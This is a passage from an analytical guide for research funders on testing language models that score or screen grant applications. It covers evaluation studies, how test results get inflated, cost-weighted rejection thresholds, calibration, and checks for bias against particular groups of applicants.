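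Model X's raw scores are badly wrong. It gives T a 5 when the reviewers gave it a 2, and a pass mark of 4 would reject nobody. But if the funder ignores the scores and rejects the bottom two in Model X's ranking, it rejects S and T, the same two the reviewers would have rejected. Model Y's bottom two are R and T, so the funder would reject R and keep S, which is weaker.

Real models behave like Model X in this respect. In one of the engineering calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the best model's scores averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a pass mark of 4 would remove about a third of the applications based on the reviewers' scores and about 1% based on the model's.

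A funder can fix this by setting the threshold on the model's ranking, but it will then reject a fixed share of applications every time. If the applications are unusually strong one year, the funder will still reject the bottom half.

### The British and Swedish tests

Thelwall and colleagues drew their 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. UKRI wanted the files kept confidential, so the team could use only models that run offline on a secure server. The six models were small or medium-sized, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

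The team gave each model the councils' assessment criteria, asked it to score every application several times with slightly different wording each time, and averaged the scores. Averaging helps because a model's answer varies from run to run. An application that gets four 4s and one 5 is probably slightly better than one that gets five 4s.

Google's Gemma 3 27B did best, using the average of ten scores:

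| Who scored the applications | Model with one person | One person with another |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The comparison with outside reviewers is fairer, because seeing the reviewers' scores first would have made the panel members' own scores more alike. The gap with the reviewers varied by call. It was very small in one social science call (0.17 against 0.19) and much wider in one engineering call (0.20 against 0.30).

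The model is about a fifth to a quarter below human level, whether the comparison uses individual reviewers' scores or their average. Its correlation of 0.26 is with the average, which is easier to predict than an individual score because reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. That figure therefore shouldn't be compared with the 0.24 correlation between two reviewers. If any two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a further reviewer should correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of three others.

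Reviewers' disagreement also limits how well any model can do. Suppose each reviewer's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise. A model that captured the shared opinion perfectly would agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other, because it would have no noise of its own. The reviewers' scores correlate with each other at 0.24, so this model's correlation with one reviewer would be the square root of that, about 0.49. Gemma's 0.19 is well below this, so noisy reviewers explain only part of its low score.

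The models were also at a disadvantage because they received only two sections of each application, the vision and the approach, although their instructions included considering the team, the costs and the ethics. UKRI couldn't supply the panels' final scores, so nobody knows how well the models would have matched the final rankings.

Thelwall and colleagues think the correlations are too weak for the final panel stage but suggest that AI might help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, or replace one reviewer. Their data don't directly support using AI for rejection, because they measured agreement across the whole ranking, and a model with a respectable overall correlation could still rank proposals near the bottom very badly. Even across the whole ranking, using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would match the reviewers only 57 to 61 per cent of the time,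 compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The Swedish evidence is similar but more limited. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall ran six models on 142 medical fellowship applications from 1994. The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.22, and the best was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B. Two panels had both scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.81.

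Gemma got its 0.33 from the titles and summaries alone, and only 0.24 with the full text. A gap this small could be luck, but across the models the main text made no clear difference, and Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". The models probably gave higher scores to topics and methods that experts tend to like, without checking whether the plan would work. That is a serious problem for automatic rejection, because a fatal flaw is often in the details.

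The models also agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts, so a funder that uses a second model to check the first gets only a partly independent second opinion.

### Larger models and head-to-head comparisons

Small offline models are the easiest for a funder to test safely, but better models are available, so the test results don't show the best that AI can do.

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest published agreement between a model and human reviewers. The study used proposals for time on three instruments at a neutron source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, every possible pair of proposals in a funding round and asked which was better. They then ranked the proposals using these comparisons instead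 of scores. A round of 40 proposals requires 780 comparisons.

They then used the wins and losses to estimate a strength for each proposal, and ranked the proposals by strength. In this method, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one proposal beats another is the first proposal's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.

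The correlation with the human ranking was mostly around 0.6, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds. That is far better than the British result, but it's unclear whether this is because the model was stronger, because it compared proposals in pairs, or because the proposals were two pages long and all competed for the same instrument. Ding and colleagues also didn't report how closely the human reviewers agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better or worse than 0.6.

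They also compared how highly the model and the human reviewers ranked the proposals that led to publications, and found no significant difference. At one instrument the model scored 0.481 and the reviewers 0.474, on a measure where a random ranking would average about 0.5. The model was no worse than the reviewers, as they say, but neither did much better than a random ranking. The check covered only accepted proposals, so it can't show how either ranking treats weak ones.

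Stanford Impact Labs also had its AI system compare proposals in pairs. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the system did as well as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that eventually won funding. It ranked a whole round for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. The comparison favoured the reviewers, since they had helped to draw up the shortlists from which the winners came. But the organisation was assessing its own system and did not name the underlying model. People there still review every proposal.

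*FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system that writes grant proposals and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score them. Human experts scored the same proposals, and their average scores were close to the model's on most of the six criteria. Similar averages are weak evidence that the model would choose the same proposals as the experts. If the experts give one proposal a 5 and another a 3, and the model does the reverse, the averages match even though the rankings are opposite. AI also wrote all the proposals, so the result may not hold for real applications.

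A funder considering a current model should repeat the British test using complete applications from its own files. The test will cost very little, but the funder must first determine whether it may send confidential applications to an outside company. Ding and colleagues used only providers that promised not to retain the data.

### How a test score gets inflated

If a developer reports that its model agrees with reviewers far more often than reviewers agree with each other, the funder should check the test for faults before believing the result.

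A model tested on old applications may have had access to the panel's decisions, either because the files contain the panel's comments or because the model learned from the web who won. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely for the Swedish awards, because models rarely know details about individual academic documents. The risk is greater for a system that searches the literature, as Stanford's does, because it may find papers or an award announcement that resulted from the proposal. Stanford doesn't say whether it blocked such material. The safest test uses applications submitted after the model's training data ends and limits any search to material that existed at the application deadline.

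Answers can also leak in less obvious ways. Ding and colleagues used the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking, which fed a little of the answer into it. They also found that the most similar pair of proposals across two consecutive rounds was a proposal and its revised resubmission. A model trained on one round and tested on the next may therefore recognise an old case. All versions of a proposal should go into the same set, either training or test.

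Easy cases also raise agreement. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. At these rates, the same reviewers would agree about 77 per cent of the time in a test with nine poor applications for every strong one, and about 58 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of each.

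Leaving out hard cases has the same effect. The correlations at Oak Ridge rose to at least 0.5 in every round once Ding and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of proposals on which the model and the humans differed most. They sensibly suggest that the committee look more closely at these proposals. But an automatic system would have no committee and would have to decide these cases itself, so the reported figure should include them.

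Some developers also tune a model on the test set, by trying many models, prompts or thresholds and reporting the best. If someone tries 20 unrelated, worthless scoring methods on 142 applications, the best will show a correlation of about 0.16 by luck alone. On 2,267 applications, it would be about 0.04. The developer should choose the model, prompt and threshold before opening the test files, and get new test files after any change.

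Finally, the result of a test on a single past call may be a fluke. A developer who had tested only one round at Oak Ridge might have reported 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the round. The funder should ask for separate results from several calls, including the worst.

### What the model has to beat

A model could pass all of these checks and still be a poor choice because something simpler works as well.

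An obvious alternative to the model is another human reviewer. Based on the reliabilities that Hesselberg and colleagues found, adding a fourth reviewer would raise the reliability of the average score from 0.40 to 0.47 at the funder with the least reliable reviews, and from 0.55 to 0.62 at the one with the most reliable. That gain is modest, and extra reviewers are hard to find. Reviewers turn down nine out of ten of UKRI's requests, according to a personal communication that Sandström and Thelwall cite. If the funder can't find another reviewer, it should test whether two reviewers and the model together predict a third reviewer's score better than the two reviewers do alone.

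A simple rule is much cheaper. It might reject applications that lack certain keywords, as in Nagarajappa and colleagues' comparison on an Indian funding programme, or rank applicants by their past grants and publications. The Swedish result makes it particularly important to compare the model with such a rule, because a model that does as well from a summary as from the whole proposal may be doing little more than matching keywords.

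A rule based on track record could also agree well with reviewers. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 NIH proposals. The reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because papers and grants are easy to count. Forscher and colleagues point out that such a shortcut is reliable but not necessarily valid. If a model agrees with reviewers no better than a publication count does, the funder has no evidence that the model is assessing the research.

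**A lottery** is the simplest method. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommend a partial lottery among shortlisted proposals. Forscher and colleagues find the idea intriguing. A model that awards grants would have to do better than that lottery. A model that rejects applications early has to do much better than a lottery among all applicants, since nobody would defend random selection as a way to find weak applications.

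The British correlations allow a rough comparison. Suppose a funder cuts half of all applications, and we count how many of those cut were in the top half by three reviewers' average score. The estimates below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that reviewers are equally good and make independent errors.

| Who or what makes the cut | Share of the reviewers' preferred half that gets rejected |
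|---|---|
| A lottery | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 41% |
| One further human reviewer | about 38% |
| Three new human reviewers | about 33% |

The model's performance falls between the lottery's and the single reviewer's, and is closer to the reviewer's. This is a reasonable argument for using it as a cheap extra opinion, but a very poor argument for letting it reject half the applications, which no single reviewer should do either. Some of the losses in the table would be mistakes by the original three reviewers, so the true false rejection rate could be lower or higher.

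A lottery's mistakes are also independent from one funding call to the next, an advantage the averages don't show. An applicant with a good proposal and a 50 per cent chance of passing the cut each time has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A model that misjudges the proposal will probably misjudge it all three times.

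## Count the errors and weigh their costs

Rejecting a good proposal and sending a weak one to reviewers do different harm, but an accuracy figure counts both errors equally, which can hide that difference. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, and we know which 100 of them are fundable.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Rejecting everyone would be 90 per cent accurate, with 100 mistakes. A model with 95 per cent accuracy makes 50. Here are two of the ways those 50 could divide:

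| | Fundable applications let through | False rejections | False acceptances | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60% | 86% (60 of 70) |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 69% (90 of 130) |

A developer could truthfully advertise either Model A or Model B as 95 per cent accurate. Model A misses 40 fundable applications and leaves reviewers a short pile of mostly good ones, while Model B misses only 10 but leaves reviewers nearly twice as much to read.

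Researchers still often report accuracy. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They show that accuracy is the right measure only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

### When the number of awards is fixed

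If 100 of 1,000 applications are fundable and the funder must make exactly 100 awards, the number of wrong rejections must equal the number of wrong awards, because each fundable application rejected leaves an award that goes to an unfundable one. At 95 per cent accuracy there are 25 of each, so recall and precision are both 75 per cent.

The numbers of false rejections and false acceptances match only because there are as many awards as fundable applications. With money for 80 awards, 95 per cent accuracy would mean 35 false rejections and 15 false acceptances. Even a perfect ranking would turn away 20 fundable applications, so the budget accounts for 20 of the 35 false rejections and the model for the other 15. A funder should ask the developer to report the two groups separately.

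When the number of places is fixed, only the order of the applications matters. Each swap replaces a good project with a bad one, so the model with fewer swaps is better, however the funder weighs rejecting a good project against accepting a bad one. Without a fixed number, the funder has to decide how far down the list to keep reading, which depends on how much harm each error does. If CRANE decided in advance to cut half of its applications, it didn't weigh these errors to choose its cutoff.

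### How the base rate changes the figures

Model B lets through 90 per cent of fundable applications and about 4.4 per cent of the others. If those two rates stay the same while the base rate changes, the other figures move a lot:

| Fundable applications per 1,000 | Accuracy of rejecting everyone | Model B's accuracy | Model B's precision | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 95.3% | 52% | 5 |
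| 100 | 90% | 95.0% | 69% | 10 |
| 300 | 70% | 93.9% | 90% | 30 |

In the first row, a model that finds nine out of ten good applications is barely more accurate than one that finds none. Precision can mislead in the other direction. A developer who tests Model B on equal numbers of fundable and unfundable applications will report a precision of about 95 per cent, but a funder with a 10 per cent base rate will get 69 per cent.

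The success rate doesn't measure the base rate, which is the share of applications that deserve funding. Figures from ERR News imply that the success rate for the European Research Council's Starting Grants fell from about 9 to about 5 per cent in one year, but that fall doesn't show what the base rate was. To estimate it, the funder would need past panels' counts of the proposals they considered fundable, including those that weren't funded.

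### The threshold rule

Suppose a false rejection costs 10 units and a needless review costs 1. Model A's mistakes cost 410 units (40 × 10 + 10) and Model B's cost 140 (10 × 10 + 40). Rejecting everyone would cost 1,000 and reading everything would cost 900, since 900 of the reviews would be needless.

With these weights, even Model A, which rejects 40 per cent of the good applications, is better than reviewing every application. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably thinks a lost project is worth more than 10 reviews.

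The same prices give a rule for single applications. Let *p* be the probability that an application is fundable. Rejecting it has an expected cost of 10 × *p*, and sending it to review has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). Rejection is cheaper when 10*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. With C(FR) for the cost of a false rejection and C(FA) for the cost of a false acceptance, the general rule is:

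reject only if *p* < C(FA) / (C(FA) + C(FR))

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A developer who leaves a model on its usual setting of "more likely than not" is therefore treating the loss of a good project as no worse than a wasted review, perhaps without noticing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely answer were true. An application with a 20 per cent chance of being fundable probably isn't, but somebody should still read it if losing a good project is much worse than wasting a review.

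The average application in the example has a 10 per cent chance, just above the threshold, so a funder that knew only the base rate should read them all. A model is useful only if it can find applications whose chances are clearly below average.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If finding a good project is worth 11 reviews to the funder, the loss from rejecting one is 10 reviews, not 11, because the funder saves the review it would have used to read the application.

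### Why the probabilities have to be right

The rule fails if the model's probabilities are wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. For example, if it gives each of 100 applications a 5 per cent chance of being fundable, about 5 of them should be fundable.

Suppose the model gives each of 300 applications a 5 per cent chance of being fundable, and the funder rejects them all because that is below the 9.1 per cent threshold. If the model is calibrated, 15 of them were fundable. The funder has lost 150 units but avoided 285 needless reviews, so rejecting them was worthwhile. But if 15 per cent were fundable, the funder has lost 45 good applications, or 450 units, to avoid 255 needless reviews.

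Many models don't produce probabilities. The British researchers asked their language models for scores, and a score of 4 out of 6 doesn't directly measure the chance that a proposal is fundable. To convert scores into probabilities, the funder can group old applications by score and calculate what share of each group was fundable. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such methods, notes that the funder needs to do this only once, because it can then move the threshold whenever the costs of errors change.

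Converting scores into probabilities takes many applications. If 2 of 40 low-scoring applications were fundable, the observed share is 5 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to 17 per cent. That range includes the 9.1 per cent threshold, so the sample can't show which side of it the true share falls on. Calibration isn't sufficient either. If 100 of 1,000 applications were fundable, a model that gave every application a 10 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

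The funder can also choose a cutoff without relying on probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries each possible cutoff on a set of old cases, adds up the cost of the errors and keeps the cutoff with the lowest total. This cutoff can differ substantially from the formula's, as it did in a bank-loan example in teaching slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, where the formula gave 75 per cent. The slides advise finding the cutoff on data that the developer didn't use to build the model, since otherwise it may just fit the quirks of those cases.

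Both methods need correct answers for low-scoring applications, which funders seldom have unless people read a sample of the rejected ones in full.

A model's probabilities can also become miscalibrated when the share of fundable applications changes, because an identical proposal then has a different chance of being fundable. Elkan gives a correction that is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For example, an application might have a 12 per cent chance of being fundable, or odds of 0.136, in a call where one in ten applications is fundable. If only one in twenty is fundable in the next call, the odds for an average application fall from 0.111 to 0.053. The odds for this application fall in proportion, to 0.065, a chance of about 6 per cent. Under the rule, the funder should read the proposal in the first call but reject it in the second.

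This is arithmetically correct, but I doubt many applicants would accept it as a reason. The correction also assumes that only the proportions of good and bad proposals have changed, not the characteristics of either group.

### From triage to final award

A false acceptance leads to one needless review at triage but wastes a grant at the award stage. Suppose a wasted grant costs as much as 30 reviews, and a full review always reaches the right answer. If *p* is the probability that an application deserves a grant, awarding it automatically has an expected cost of 30 × (1 − *p*) reviews, while reviewing it first costs one review. Automatic award is cheaper only when *p* is above 29/30, or about 97 per cent.

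With these prices, the funder would reject applications below 9 per cent, fund those above 97 per cent, and have people read everything in between. An application with a 60 per cent chance should clearly survive triage, but it would be reckless to fund it unread. Few applications lie near both thresholds, so testing the system near one provides very little evidence of how it performs near the other.

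### Keywords against a language model in India

Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested two screening methods on 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. A committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected 636, so the base rate was 33.7 per cent.

Both methods relied mainly on the proposals' stated objectives. One looked for keywords from hand-made lists, which reflected the call's preference for policy research over technology research. The other asked a large language model (LLM) whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes, and fixed rules excluded any proposal containing explicitly out-of-scope phrases.

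| | Keyword method | LLM method |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals let through | 255 | 148 |
| False rejections | 68 | 175 |
| False acceptances | 115 | 96 |
| Correct rejections | 521 | 540 |
| Accuracy | 80.92% | 71.74% |
| Precision | 68.92% | 60.66% |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |

The LLM method rejected more than half of the proposals the committee had selected. Its accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because rejecting every proposal would have scored 66.3 per cent.

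Nagarajappa and colleagues conclude that the keyword method suits early screening better than the LLM method, and it plainly does. But if a false rejection counts as 10 units and a needless review as 1, the keyword method's errors total 795 units and the LLM method's total 1,846, while reading all 959 proposals would have totaled only 636. With those weights, neither method should have been used to reject proposals. The keyword method beats reading everything only if a false rejection counts as less than about 7.7 needless reviews, and the LLM method only if it counts as less than about 3.1.

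In the table, the keyword method rejected 589 proposals, of which the committee wanted 68, or 11.5 per cent. That is above the 9.1 per cent threshold, so the rejected pile was worth reading. For the LLM method the share was 24.5 per cent. For Model A it was only 4.3 per cent, even though its recall is worse than the keyword method's, because fundable applications were much rarer to begin with.

The base rate also affects how the methods compare on accuracy. If both kept the same error rates in a funding call where one proposal in ten was worth selecting, their accuracies would be 81.6 and 81.0 per cent. A funder comparing only accuracy would think them equally good, although one would still find 79 per cent of the good proposals and the other 46 per cent.

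The study is weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, print the prompt, or separate the model's rejections from those made by the fixed rules. Each method gave only a yes or no, so readers can't tell how the LLM would have done with a more lenient threshold. The researchers say they did not set out to benchmark particular models. They also describe no separate test set, so they may have adjusted the keyword lists on the same proposals they used to evaluate the methods.

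The committee's decisions served as the correct answers, and they were about whether to send proposals to peer review, not whether to fund them. Keywords are well suited to checking whether a proposal fits a call, but they would probably be much worse for judging whether its plan would work.

The two methods disagreed on 314 proposals, which suggests that it would be safer to reject only the 495 that both methods rejected. The funder would then lose at most 68 good proposals, and perhaps far fewer, but it would have to read 464 proposals instead of the keyword method's 370. The "la Caixa" Foundation does something similar with three models. It removes a proposal only if all three agree, and two people check it first. In the Foundation's 2022 trial on 546 proposals, at least one model flagged 216 for removal, a majority flagged 160 and all three flagged 116 (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and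 colleagues, 2024, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*).

### What a lost project costs

Nagarajappa and colleagues call a false rejection irrecoverable, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that discarding a valuable proposal is much worse than reviewing a poor one. Neither paper quantifies the difference, but the "la Caixa" programme's figures allow a rough estimate.

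Selection costs the Foundation about 3 per cent of the programme's funding. In 2023 the programme had €25 million and received 493 applications, so selection cost roughly €1,500 per application, including the interviews. A single research organisation can receive up to €500,000.

After a false rejection, the €500,000 goes to another project, so the loss to research is only the difference in value between the rejected project and its replacement. If that difference is 5 per cent of the grant, the loss is €25,000, or about 16 times the cost of selection per application. If it is 1 per cent, the loss is about 3 times that cost. Funders with many more good applications than grants may therefore lose less from each false rejection than they fear.

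This reasoning depends on the rejected projects being ordinary. In the "la Caixa" trial, the models flagged one proposal that the normal process later funded, and it was very different from the projects that usually succeed there. If a model mostly rejects unusual work, the average difference between neighbours in a ranking is a poor measure of what the funder loses. Unusual projects aren't necessarily better. Reviewers had mixed opinions of the flagged proposal, partly because they thought its impact was too local.

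Rejection also harms the applicant in ways that funding a replacement project does not make up for. Someone whose proposal a model rejects loses the weeks spent writing it and gets no expert opinion on how to improve it. If the funder decides that these losses matter, it should include them when it estimates the harm of a false rejection.

### What human review costs

Reading every application takes reviewers' time, but this is a smaller part of the total cost than funders sometimes imply. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people involved in schemes at two funders. They estimated that the application process cost 13 per cent of the value of the grants, and that applicants bore 89 per cent of that cost. Only 11 per cent of those surveyed replied, so the figures are rough. *What do we know about grant peer review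 in the health sciences?* gives older estimates of 10 to 35 per cent and also found that the burden falls mainly on applicants.

By Pollitt and colleagues' figures, everyone other than the applicants spends about £1.40 for every £100 awarded. If the same proportions held for CRANE's £580,000 call, this spending would come to about £8,300, and rejecting half of the applications unread would save perhaps £4,000. The saving may well be larger, since small grants tend to cost more to assess relative to their size. But the largest cost is the applicants' own, and they incur it before a model screens their applications.

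The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Suppose that reading everything holds up 100 projects by three months, and the funder thinks each month of delay to a project costs as much as one review. That adds 300 units to the 900 for reading everything. Model B would then cost less unless a false rejection cost more than 116 units, compared with 86 without the delay. The funder should count only the delay it can't remove by other means, and distributed peer review has already removed much of the delay in UKRI's pilot.

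The calculations so far have also assumed that human reviewers never make mistakes. That is generous, because Thelwall and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers' scores on 4,000 social science proposals. Suppose a full review recognises only 70 of the 100 fundable applications. If Model B screens first and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers', 90 fundable applications reach the reviewers, who recognise 63. The funder then loses 7 good projects by automating, instead of the 10 it would lose if reviewers were perfect. It loses even fewer if the model tends to reject the same good proposals that reviewers would have rejected.

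Screening could even improve the reviewers' decisions. Giving each of 1,000 applications three reviews takes 3,000 reviews. After Model B's cut, the funder could give each of the remaining 130 applications 14 reviews, the top of the range that the Norwegian study found necessary for good reliability, and still need only 1,820. This is probably the best argument for automatic rejection, but it works only if the funder uses the saved time for more reviews of the remaining applications.

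### Who should set the costs

The developer shouldn't decide how much weight each kind of error gets, because the weights express what the funder values. *Funding by Algorithm* advises funders to measure precision and recall and to review false positives and negatives regularly. It also says that human expertise is the best guide to which differences matter to the organisation. The person who authorises the system should consult the people the errors will affect, then approve the weights or take them to the funder's board.

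Panel members and applicants have different interests. Needless reviews take up panel members' time, while false rejections harm applicants, although applicants also suffer from slow decisions. Many researchers serve in both roles at different times. Before a call opens, the funder should ask applicants how they weigh these errors, because none of them yet knows whether the model would reject their proposal.

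Few people can say offhand how many needless reviews they would accept to save one good application, but choosing between two outcomes is easier. The funder could ask people whether they would rather have reviewers read all 1,000 applications and lose no good ones, or read 130 and lose 10. Reading everything adds 870 reviews, of which 10 save good applications and 860 are needless. Anyone who prefers it therefore values each good application saved at 86 needless reviews or more. The funder can then change the numbers until the person finds it hard to choose.

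People may also question whether the saving is worthwhile. When the "la Caixa" Foundation discussed its trial with the reviewers who had checked the flagged proposals, many doubted that removing so few proposals was useful, and some suggested a lottery after the initial screening instead. The Foundation replied that about 30 per cent of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, and that any reduction helped.

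Current practice gives a rough check on how a funder weighs false rejections against needless reviews. If one application in ten is fundable, reading everything makes sense only if a false rejection is at least as bad as 9 needless reviews. If one in twenty is fundable, the minimum is 19. A funder that has always read everything but now says a false rejection is only as bad as 3 needless reviews should explain what has changed, though it may have read everything out of habit.

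### Whether the conclusion survives other prices

The answers will vary, so the funder should repeat the calculation across the whole range. For the 1,000 applications, with a needless review at 1 unit and perfect human review, the totals are:

| Cost of a false rejection | Model A | Model B | Read everything | Reject everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 70 | 900 | 300 |
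| 10 | 410 | 140 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,210 | 340 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 4,010 | 1,040 | 900 | 10,000 |

Model B is better than Model A whenever a false rejection is worse than a needless review, so the funder can choose between them without settling exactly how much worse. It is less certain whether the funder should use a model at all, because Model A stops being worthwhile when a false rejection is weighted at about 22 units, and Model B at 86.

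Flores and colleagues recommend judging a model over the range of error weights that people consider plausible, since an average over every possible weight would include some that nobody believes. If panels, applicants and the funder give answers between 5 and 50, Model B passes throughout and Model A fails in the upper half of the range. If the answers run from 20 to 200, further testing of Model B on the same applications won't settle the matter, and the funder has to decide which weight it is prepared to defend to the people it rejects. The funder should write down the range before it sees the model's results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a weight that favours a system it has already paid for.

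## Test whether errors fall on particular groups and kinds of proposal

Adding up the harm from errors treats every false rejection alike, whoever it affects. In the earlier example, Model B let through 90 of 100 fundable applications and rejected 10. Suppose that 20 of the 100 were interdisciplinary, and that 8 of the 10 rejected were among them. Recall would be 60 per cent for interdisciplinary work (12 of 20) and 97.5 per cent for everything else (78 of 80), but the developer could truthfully report 90 per cent overall without revealing the difference.

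A funder can find such a gap only by calculating recall separately for each group.

### Which groups to test

The obvious characteristics to test are sex, ethnicity, career stage, institution and first language for applicants, and field, method, novelty and whether the work crosses disciplines for proposals. Studies of human reviewers suggest that institution and field deserve as much attention as sex and ethnicity, which funders tend to think of first.

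In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had experienced reviewers rescore 1,200 old applications to the NIH. After adjustment for other characteristics, applications from the institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse on a nine-point scale. Applications from early-career researchers scored about 0.2 points worse, and the applicant's sex made no significant difference.

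A model's errors can fall on a whole discipline. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* reports that both men and women in such disciplines get lower evaluations. If a model marked down one of these disciplines, comparing men and women within it would not reveal the error.

Career stage needs a separate test partly because early success makes later success more likely. In a RoRI study of more than 100,000 applications, 26 per cent of those who won early-career funding also won funding later, compared with 15 per cent of those who were turned down, according to Science|Business. A model that treats past grants as a sign of quality would widen this gap. It might also score women lower, since their awards averaged about $342,000 and men's $659,000 in a meta-analysis reported in Lab Manager's *Gender Gap Found in Research Grant Award Amounts,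 Re-Applications*.

Novelty and method are harder to test because funders seldom record them, so someone has to label the old applications, preferably without knowing which ones were funded. The University of Tartu has asked the Estonian Research Council to check how AI evaluation affects different research traditions, methods and unconventional ideas. The council's director told ERR News that its trial, which compares AI assessments with past expert evaluations, is meant to examine these risks.

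The funder should write down its list of groups before it sees any results. Otherwise a developer can leave out the groups that did badly, and a critic can keep dividing the applicants until some group looks mistreated.

### What past decisions carry into the labels

A model trained on past decisions can copy any prejudice in them. But a gap in past success rates doesn't prove that the panels were unfair, as two much-cited cases show.

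The first is Swedish. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, used Sweden's freedom of information law to get the score sheets for a round of medical research fellowships. Sixty-two men and 52 women had applied, and 16 men and 4 women won, so the success rates were 26 and 8 per cent. To see whether the men simply had better records, Wennerås and Wold added up the impact factors of the journals in which each applicant had published. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers get in a year.)

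Reviewers rated each applicant's competence from 0 to 4. The rating rose by 0.0033 for each impact point, and men got 0.21 more than women with the same total. A woman therefore needed about 64 extra points to match a man's rating (0.21 / 0.0033; 95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 93). The average applicant had 40 points, so a woman needed 104 to match a man with that total, which Wennerås and Wold described as being 2.5 times more productive. Applicants with ties to a committee member got a similar bonus, even though that member took no part in scoring them.

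This result is now in serious doubt. Ulf Sandström reproduced the calculations from the archived records, but he writes in *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?* that the gender effect "largely disappears" once the analysis allows for differences between committees and fields. Wennerås and Wold had included committee and field among their variables, but they treated an impact point as worth the same in all of them. Some fields published mostly in national journals and reports, which earned few points or none. Sandström (2024) goes further in *Reproducibility*, the page for his data, and says that men were at a disadvantage after normalisation. The 114 applications can't settle the question, because the result can vanish or even reverse with the choice of model.

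Larger and more recent studies mostly find little difference between men's and women's success rates. Ginther (2022) found few cases in the United States where women were at a disadvantage, although women in the 28 countries of the European Union were 3 per cent less likely to get funding. RoRI found no clear difference across more than 70,000 applications to eight funders. But in nearly 24,000 Canadian applications, women did worse when the funder explicitly asked reviewers to judge the lead investigator, according to *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment*. A funder could test a model for the same effect by having it score old applications with and without the applicant's CV.

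The second case, racial differences in NIH awards, has held up better. In 2011 the economist Donna Ginther and colleagues reported that the NIH had funded 29.3 per cent of applications from white researchers and 17.1 per cent of those from Black researchers between 2000 and 2006. A significant gap remained after they adjusted for training, employer, past awards and other factors. A second team found rates of 17.7 and 10.7 per cent for 2011 to 2015. Taffe and Gilpin (2021), in *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*, point out that white applicants were still about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as Black applicants.

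Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* (Ginther, Basner and colleagues, 2018) found that applicants' publication records explained part of it. Taffe and Gilpin put that part at about a quarter, but a more recent paper puts it at roughly half. Research topic seemed to explain another fifth. However, the NIH's institutes fund very different shares of their applications, and *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) suggests that these differences explain most or all of the apparent effect of topic.

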